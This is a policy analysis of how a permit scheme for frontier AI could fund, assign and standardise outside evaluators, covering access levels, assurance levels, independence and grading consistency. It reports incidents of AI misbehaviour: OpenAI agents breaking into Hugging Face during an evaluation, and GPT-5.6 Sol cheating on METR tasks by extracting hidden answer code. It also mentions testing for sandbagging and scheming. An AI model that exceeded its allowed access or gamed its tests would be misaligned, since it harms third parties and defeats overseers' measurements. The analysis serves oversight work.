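Capability testing measures what a model can do, such as writing software that breaks into other computers. In safeguard testing, evaluators try to get past the protections meant to stop people from misusing that ability, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A company audit covers how the developer runs its business, including who can copy the model, who decides when to release it and whether staff follow the written safety policy.

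Suppose a capability test shows that a model can write working attack software. A safeguard test shows that the public version refuses almost every request for it. An audit shows that 300 employees use a version without those safeguards, and that any of them could take a copy home. All three findings are correct, but a regulator who saw only the safeguard test would set the multiplier too low.

A regulator would need all three jobs done to set a risk multiplier. Christoph wants the multiplier to reflect both safeguards and the risk of misuse, so the regulator needs to know what the model can do and how well its filter works. The audit shows whether the filter will stay in place. It is also the only job an evaluator can do before a training run, so a provisional multiplier would depend mostly on it.

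*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an evaluator can be right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk. The evaluator may test the flagship model and miss a riskier one that only employees use. The company may add a tool or relax a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The company may also protect its public service well but store the model's parameters badly, so that a thief could take them and run the model without the filter.

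Company audits are the least developed of the three jobs. Brundage and colleagues found that by December 2025 outside assessments mostly covered capabilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception, but rarely safeguards or company governance. Even the established tests may not predict much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

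### What different levels of access reveal

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer would. An answer that explains how to make a nerve agent proves that the model has that ability, but failure to get one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or more computing time might have produced the answer. The developer can help by turning off the filters, which lets the evaluator tell whether the model is unable to answer or is being blocked from answering, and better estimate the worst case, in which the filters fail.

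Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and samples of its training and testing records. The evaluator can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check statistically that the model under test is the one customers use. White-box access includes the parameters, so the evaluator can study the model's internal calculations in detail or train it further to see whether a hidden ability emerges.

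Even white-box access to one model won't reveal another model that the developer hasn't mentioned. An evaluator looking for undisclosed models needs records of how the company allocated its compute, and preferably conversations with the people who used it.

When evaluators test a model matters, as well as how deeply they test it. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive AI behaviour, argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would be one of those evaluators, so it stands to benefit, but its point about timing seems right. A permit scheme that tested only finished models would miss whatever a model did during training.

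Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, and evaluators have secrets to protect too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator lacks privacy from the developer. The Attestable Audits prototype addressed this problem with a protected processor. Brundage and colleagues report a similar trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the software group OpenMined on H100s, though only with small systems that no customer was using.

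### How much assurance can today's audits give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What it could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system, mostly through its interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed models and training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
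| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with grey-box access and staff interviews | Negligence; a selective choice of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring with white-box access | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
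| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. In one of the first examples, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggests that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but calls both dates uncertain.

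An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the developer says and can't rule out an undisclosed training run. A multiplier based on that audit would therefore rely on the developer's word for some of the facts a cheat would be most likely to lie about. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out large undisclosed runs, but only with an accurate account of the developer's compute. The audit used to set the permit's multiplier therefore depends on the meter to find missing models. If a developer used 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and the meter had an error of 10%, the auditor couldn't tell from the total whether a run of 10²⁶ FLOP was missing.

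The costs also favour large developers. A better grade is worth $1.2 million on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would use up most of that. If the regulator also accepted AAL-1, a developer of that size would sensibly buy the cheaper audit, which is less likely to find problems.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more business if governments adopted its proposals. The levels are just as useful despite this, and the paper openly describes what evaluators can't yet do.

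### Why a developer shouldn't choose its own evaluator

An evaluator that depends on developers for work has a reason to please them, because strict grades may lose it the next contract. An AAL-1 audit might cost $500,000, while the grade it supports could be worth 48 times as much to the developer. The developer could reward a lenient evaluator with years of further work and still gain far more than it spent.

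Financial auditors have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI evaluators have very few potential clients, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of leading laboratories at roughly five.

Developers have their own reasons to want accurate tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment, and a company about to release a dangerous model would presumably want to know. But a permit charge would weaken this motive, because a developer that hired a strict evaluator would face a larger charge as well as the bad publicity it already risks.

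Removing the fee doesn't remove the whole conflict, as an investigation of OpenAI showed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR took no payment from OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

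OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report and suggested other edits. METR and Redwood said the other changes removed nothing important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for access has a reason to be tactful even if it is unpaid. It may also depend on the developer for resources. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that METR gets computing credits from laboratories it works with.

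An honest evaluator may sometimes decline to give a grade. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. A permit scheme would need a rule for such cases, or a developer could keep asking evaluators until one agreed to give a grade. The regulator could charge the highest multiplier until it had a grade, which would at least remove the developer's incentive to delay.

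### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to reduce this conflict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which they randomly selected for a new system:

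1. Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could no longer bargain over it.
3. Other technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and were more truthful under the new one, so differences between auditors can't explain the result.

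The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it is good evidence for the whole package but can't show how much each part contributed or whether a central fund would work alone.

An AI developer near the boundary between two multipliers has as much reason to want a favourable reading as a factory near the legal limit. The remedy is harder to copy in AI, partly because there are so few evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and evaluators specialise in different problems, so a regulator couldn't assign them as freely as people who measure smoke. If only four evaluators were qualified for a job, random assignment would send each back to the same developer about one time in four.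 It would still help, because the developer couldn't punish a strict evaluator by hiring another.

Checking the work would also be harder. A second inspector can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the numbers. An AI evaluator can repeat the same test on the same model, with hashes to prove that nothing has changed, but this would only expose an invented score, not a badly chosen test. Two evaluators who designed their own tests might honestly disagree.

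The experiment also relied on a regulator with legal power over the factories. Factories presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on a truthful report. A voluntary AI evaluation has no such authority, and the developer can still withhold documents or delay a visit. Central payment would therefore need a legal right of access alongside it, or developers would keep most of their influence over the evaluation.

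### Four sources of money

**The developer** can pay the evaluator directly, which is the easiest arrangement to start and requires no new law. To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues would make evaluators disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping around, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They accept direct payment only up to AAL-2. At AAL-3, they require someone other than the audited company to pay.

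A permit scheme could fund evaluations with a surcharge on each permit. A 2.5% surcharge on the example run's $40 million base charge would raise $1 million, enough for an AAL-2 audit at the lowest estimate. The same surcharge on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would raise only $50,000, so large developers would have to subsidise the evaluation of small ones. That seems reasonable if the alternative is a cheap audit that finds little. A fixed charge per FLOP would be safer than a percentage of the permit price, because a percentage would raise almost nothing if permits became nearly worthless, as they did in the early European carbon market.

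The government could pay outside evaluators with public money or evaluate the systems itself. Khan argues that because there are so few laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could recruit enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have so much power over AI oversight. They prefer private auditors under public supervision.

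Public money wouldn't guarantee strict grades either. The American government already has an evaluation body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Hatheway points out that it works through voluntary agreements and presents itself as industry's main point of contact in government. A government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly may be as forgiving as an evaluator that wants another contract. Hatheway suggests combining public and philanthropic funding so that no single source has too much influence. Philanthropic funding can grow quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC (2026). In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions. But donors can change their minds, so a compulsory scheme couldn't depend on them.

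Gabriel Weil argues for letting insurers choose the evaluators, because insurers pay for the harm when evaluators miss a danger. However, they pay only for dangers their policies cover.

Who selects the evaluator probably matters more than who pays the fee. If developers paid a levy but still picked their evaluators, strict evaluators would still lose business. In the nearest equivalent to the Gujarat system, a levy on permits would fund the evaluations, the regulator would assign evaluators, and a government laboratory would repeat some of their tests. No published permit proposal appears to combine all three.

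### The pledges and contracts of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge and promised the evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and give both sets of reports to an independent committee of its board. This arrangement is the closest to a company audit. But the accord is a voluntary one-page document, and the National Law Review points out that it doesn't set qualifications for the auditor, define independence or require anyone to publish the results.

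Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It will pay for the work directly, although it wrote in a blog post quoted by CNBC that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

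Publication became another source of disagreement. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over full reports and said it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose any major redactions.

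For a permit, the regulator could get the full report even if the public didn't. Khan suggests something similar for the transparency reports that OpenAI wants federal law to require. The developer would file an unredacted copy in confidence, and someone else would settle disputes over redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

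| Assessor | Main task | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; no publication of what staff tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
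| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more than a public interface offers. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

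Critics mainly complain that this isn't the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessment team and chooses which staff they can meet. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

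None of the four agreements would produce a risk multiplier. They mostly concern whether models behave as OpenAI intends, and thezvi notes that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. They also don't include a general test of how much harm an outsider could do with the model.

### OpenAI's dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the employees had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

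OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to outside assessment. The public accounts don't establish why the company dismissed them. They may have broken a rule while trying to help an evaluator, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

The dispute matters for permits because evaluators often need staff to tell them where to look. Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who knew about an undeclared training run might reasonably keep quiet. A legal right to speak confidentially to a permit evaluator would help, provided it also protected genuine trade secrets. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the evaluators' open letter asking for protection from retaliation.

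### Laws on outside evaluation

California has gone further than the White House accord by putting outside evaluation into law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bills. Fathom, a policy non-profit, promotes a model in which a government licenses these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight the organisations could start "rubber-stamping" work to keep their clients.

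Licensing gives evaluators a reason to be careful, since they could lose their licence, and a registry makes them easier to find and compare. Neither removes the conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator.

In its June blueprint, OpenAI says it wants Congress to use state measures on frontier AI safety as a model, including Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also proposes that every large frontier developer hire an independent auditor each year. Khan objects that the auditor would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with undemanding rules could pass easily, so a permit multiplier would need the same standard for every company.

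Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026, with independent verification organisations as a central provision. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI told one of the sponsors that it supported that provision.

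## Would different evaluators give the same system the same grade?

Even if a regulator assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy, so that none gained by pleasing a developer, two honest evaluators could still grade the same system differently. The developer's bill would then depend on which one was assigned. No published study appears to compare two evaluators' overall risk grades for the same frontier system, so the evidence comes from narrower comparisons of test scores and ratings.

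Repeatability means the same evaluator gets the same result when it runs a test again. Reproducibility means different evaluators get the same result from the same test. Comparability means a regulator can put results from different tests, or for different developers, on one scale. A permit scheme needs all three. Comparability is the hardest to achieve because every developer would pay according to the same set of multipliers, even though their systems and evaluators differed.

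*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a test score as depending on the model, the version of the test, how the evaluator runs it, the computing budget, the judge, the date and some chance. Two evaluators can differ on any of these without noticing.

### Chance, and how many attempts to allow

A test has a limited number of questions, and a different selection would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this is the standard error:

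standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets half of 500 questions right, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Two evaluators who each drew their own 500 questions would get scores more than 6 points apart about one time in twenty, even if they did everything else identically. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

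The model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by government institutes from several countries. Two open models tried each of 79 hacking exercises ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the exercises, and the other did so in 57%. The average success rate became steadier over the first five attempts, but only a little steadier over the next five.

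When a model solves an exercise on only some attempts, its grade depends heavily on the scoring rule. If it succeeds on 20% of attempts, an evaluator who reports the average will score it at 20%. An evaluator who asks whether it can succeed at least once in ten attempts will find that it does so 89% of the time. The average better describes an ordinary user's experience, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A permit scheme would have to set one rule for each risk, because evaluators who chose their own could give widely different grades to a model that behaved identically for both.

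### When three governments tested the same model

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran the same public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results:

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
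| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On the maths test, the gap of more than 5 points came mostly from differences in the institutes' software. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs extracted the final answer from its working in different ways. The institutes found this by sharing code and reading one another's transcripts. Singapore's score for the same model then rose by 6.3 points.

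The reading test is more troubling because nobody made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. The American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, with stated margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4. Those margins covered only chance variation within each team's method, so a regulator who relied on them would have been far too confident in either score.

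Ordinary settings don't always have such large effects. In the hacking exercises, Seah and colleagues found that changing the instructions or removing a tool made little difference overall, though one model did worse when its word choice was made more random. The choice of test mattered most. One model solved about 68% of the exercises in Intercode but only about 11% of those in Cybench, a harder set, although in both the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Two evaluators who each used a different one of these sets might therefore disagree about whether the model is a capable hacker or harmless.

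A flawed test can also make evaluators agree. One Intercode exercise gave the model the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every evaluator who used that exercise would have underestimated the model in the same way.

### One model served by several companies

Evaluators may disagree because they didn't test quite the same thing. Many compute providers offer the same open-weight models (models with downloadable parameters) but can set them up differently. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing models, warns that some providers may serve compressed versions without saying so. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that maximum text length also varies between providers, which could matter in a test with long documents.

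*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined measure of quality and 9.5 points apart on a test of competition mathematics. Some of the difference may be due to chance. If each maths score had a standard error of about 2.6 points, 19 identical services would typically show a gap of 9.5 points between the best and worst. The result is therefore a good reason to check which service an evaluator used, but weaker evidence that the services differed by that much.

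*DiFR* (2025) used a more direct check. It sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and compared the output with that of its own reference copy. It turned off deliberate randomness and collected about 500,000 tokens from each service. Some services stayed close to the reference and others diverged substantially. A divergence could come from heavy compression or from a harmless difference in how the conversation was formatted, so the comparison can't show whether a service is worse.

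Permits would mostly apply to closed frontier models, which fewer companies serve, but the same problem could still arise if a developer changed the compression or settings between two evaluations. The hash checks in the attestation chain would reveal a changed model file, and a signed record of the harness would cover many of the other settings.

### The harness and the treatment of cheating

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a harness can affect a model's score. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that come without instructions and can be completely solved by people. In September 2026, it published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

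The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model has to select what to write down and carry forward. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

The headline scores were also measured at different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, the system scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the one that used OpenAI's features. Across all effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but stayed above 96% with OpenAI's features. Evaluators using different harnesses would therefore reach different conclusions about how much reasoning effort affects the score.

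ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both the standard harness and developers' own tools, because the first compares models under equal conditions and the second measures what a model can do with its maker's help. A regulator setting a risk multiplier should probably give more weight to the second, since customers and attackers will use whatever tools make the model work best. But each developer's tools are different, so these results compare models less evenly.

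Even specialists can confuse results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the reasoning and compressing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI wanted a high score, so it had an obvious reason to point this out. If a test measured a dangerous ability and a high score increased the permit bill, a developer would have a reason to keep quiet about the same two settings.

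GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem for METR (2026), which tried in June to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
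|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, because the model didn't do the intended task. That makes sense for measuring programming ability, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks could see skill at finding holes in a testing system as evidence of danger. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and it believes the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators might therefore observe different amounts of cheating and also score it differently.

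The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, yet METR still reached a single conclusion about risk. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator without those results might have found it harder to choose a grade, so evaluators would need the same background evidence to grade consistently.

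### Where people have to judge

In another part of the government exercise, Seah and colleagues tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. People read the records of what the agents did and marked each as a pass, a fail or impossible to assess, but they sometimes disagreed about the same record. One difficult question was whether an agent could safely send somebody's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. In doubtful cases, some people chose a pass or a fail where others chose impossible to assess.

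Using AI models as judges would be cheaper, but one judge model disagreed with the human verdict in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient than people. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, human readers failed it for starting, while some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished. If two evaluators used the same judge model, their grades would agree more closely, but both would probably be too generous.

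Judgement plays an even larger part in assessments of companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

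One researcher gave the first scores in three of the four areas, and a second did so for governance. Two others reviewed all 780 scores, and the group discussed them until few disagreements remained. They published the reason for every score, which lets outsiders challenge individual decisions. However, the method description doesn't include how often the raters agreed before their discussions. The reviewers also checked existing scores instead of scoring the policies independently, so the final agreement can't show what a different team would have decided.

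The effect of disagreement depends on whether it is random. Suppose that all criteria counted equally and a rater was off by 15 points on each, the difference between "barely acknowledged" at 10% and "partially addressed" at 25%. If the errors were independent and went in both directions, most would cancel out and the total would typically be wrong by about 2 points. If the rater was always too strict, the total would be 15 points too low, which is the gap between the median developer and second-placed OpenAI.

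Meta, at 21%, and Google DeepMind, at 20%, are also less than two points apart. AI Lab Watch, another ratings project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues say they assessed only written commitments, while other ratings included things like published safety research. Both ratings could be right about what they measured, but if a regulator accepted either one, Meta could choose the more favourable. The paper discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped write the policy of G42, the developer that came third.

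### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To report how well evaluators agree, a regulator needs more than the percentage of matching grades, because some grades will match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented case, evaluators A and B independently give 100 systems a multiplier of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.4:

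| | B gives 0.8 | B gives 1.0 | B gives 1.4 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0.8 | 45 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| A gives 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| A gives 1.4 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| Total for B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The evaluators agree on 45 + 12 + 13 = 70 systems, or 70%. If each had assigned the same number of each grade at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of systems, on 1.0 for 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, and on 1.4 for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 40% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which means the evaluators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

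Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, although confusing 0.8 with 1.4 costs a developer three times as much as confusing 0.8 with 1.0. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement according to its cost. It is about 0.58 here, slightly higher than ordinary kappa, because only four systems received grades from opposite ends of the scale.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every system gets the same grade. If two evaluators each call 95% of systems ordinary and 5% dangerous, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa slightly below zero. That low kappa would be a fair warning if the scheme existed mainly to find the dangerous 5%, but a regulator who published only the 90% agreement would make the evaluators look reliable.

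A larger problem for frontier AI is the small number of systems. With 100 systems, as in the table, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. With 12, the number of developers that Stelling and colleagues rated, it would run from about 0.07 to 0.93, and the regulator could not tell whether its evaluators agreed almost perfectly or hardly at all.

### Grading errors compared with metering errors

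The example run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs $40 million in permits at a multiplier of 1. Errors in the grade and in the compute count would change that bill as follows:

| Difference | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|
| The meter is wrong by 5% | $2 million |
| One method counts repeated calculations and the other doesn't | About $15 million |
| The regulator assumes full utilisation when the true figure is 40% | $60 million |
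| One evaluator gives 0.8 and another gives 1.0 | $8 million |
| One evaluator gives 0.8 and another gives 1.4 | $24 million |

The worst grading disagreement changes the bill by 12 times as much as a 5% error in the meter. Such disagreements might be rare, but if all 100 systems in the kappa example had runs of this size, the bills based on the two evaluators' grades would still differ by an average of $3.84 million, nearly twice the error from the meter.

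On these figures, grading matters more than metering if the regulator has a reasonably good meter. If it has only billing records, metering could easily be the bigger problem. But the two largest metering differences in the table are fairly simple to fix, because the regulator can decide which operations count and read utilisation from the chips' counters. Writing a rule that makes two evaluators agree on how dangerous a new system is would be much harder. If the multiplier varied as widely as Mehta's scores, a wrong grade would be even more expensive.

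### Ways to make grades more consistent

Evaluators could follow a fixed protocol. The network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The paper advises outside evaluators to record the test version, the settings and the company that served the model. They should improve their instructions on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, run several trials, and check AI judges against human ones. These steps would have exposed both causes of disagreement in the 2024 tests fairly quickly.

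The document also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to detect a faulty copy of a model, but it could bias the results, because evaluators who look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Under a permit scheme, evaluators should search equally hard for mistakes when the results match.

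The advice mainly covers automated capability tests. It leaves out attempts to get past safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and it deals only partly with agents. A risk multiplier would depend heavily on these, so following the advice would standardise only part of the grade.

Shared reference models would help the regulator detect evaluators that are consistently strict or lenient. The regulator could keep several models unchanged and have every evaluator grade them each year. If one evaluator regularly gave 1.2 where the others gave 1.0, the regulator could investigate or adjust its other grades. Open-weight models are convenient because everyone can run an identical copy, but an evaluator that grades them consistently may be less consistent with a stronger closed model.

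Reference models would also help when the tests change. Costa compared the time horizons of seven models before and after METR revised its tasks. A model with twice another's horizon on the old version tended to have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, so multiplying old results by a fixed factor would not convert them into new ones. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would take about 31 models measured on both versions, assuming they varied as much as the original seven. A regulator that revised its tests every year would struggle to find that many frontier models.

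The regulator could order blind repeat tests, in which a second evaluator grades the same system without knowing the first result. This would provide the independent pairs of grades needed to calculate kappa. For the example run, a second audit is cheap compared with the $24 million that depends on the grade. For much smaller runs, it would make sense to retest a random sample of systems and spread the cost across all permits.

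Evaluators could also publish an error range with each grade, but the regulator would need a rule for using it. Suppose an evaluator reports a multiplier of 1.1, give or take 0.1. If the regulator charged at the top of the range, the example developer would pay $48 million instead of $44 million, so the developer would have a reason to spend up to $4 million on more precise testing. Charging at the bottom would give developers a reason to prefer less precise tests. The range should cover differences between evaluators' methods as well as chance, or it would be as misleading as the narrow margins in the 2024 reading test.

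Broad grade bands make small disagreements between evaluators less likely to change the multiplier, but they don't necessarily reduce the average cost of disagreement. Suppose a risk score from 0 to 100 set the multiplier smoothly between 0.8 and 1.4. Each point would change the example bill by $240,000, so a 5-point disagreement would always cost $1.2 million. With only two bands, divided at a score of 50 and given multipliers of 0.8 and 1.4, the same disagreement would usually cost nothing, but it would cost $24 million if the scores fell on opposite sides of 50. If systems' scores were spread evenly, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the average cost would again be $1.2 million.

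Bands would therefore concentrate disagreements in the few systems near a boundary, and the regulator could save its repeat tests for those. But the developers of these systems, like the factories in Gujarat, would have the most to gain from influencing the result.

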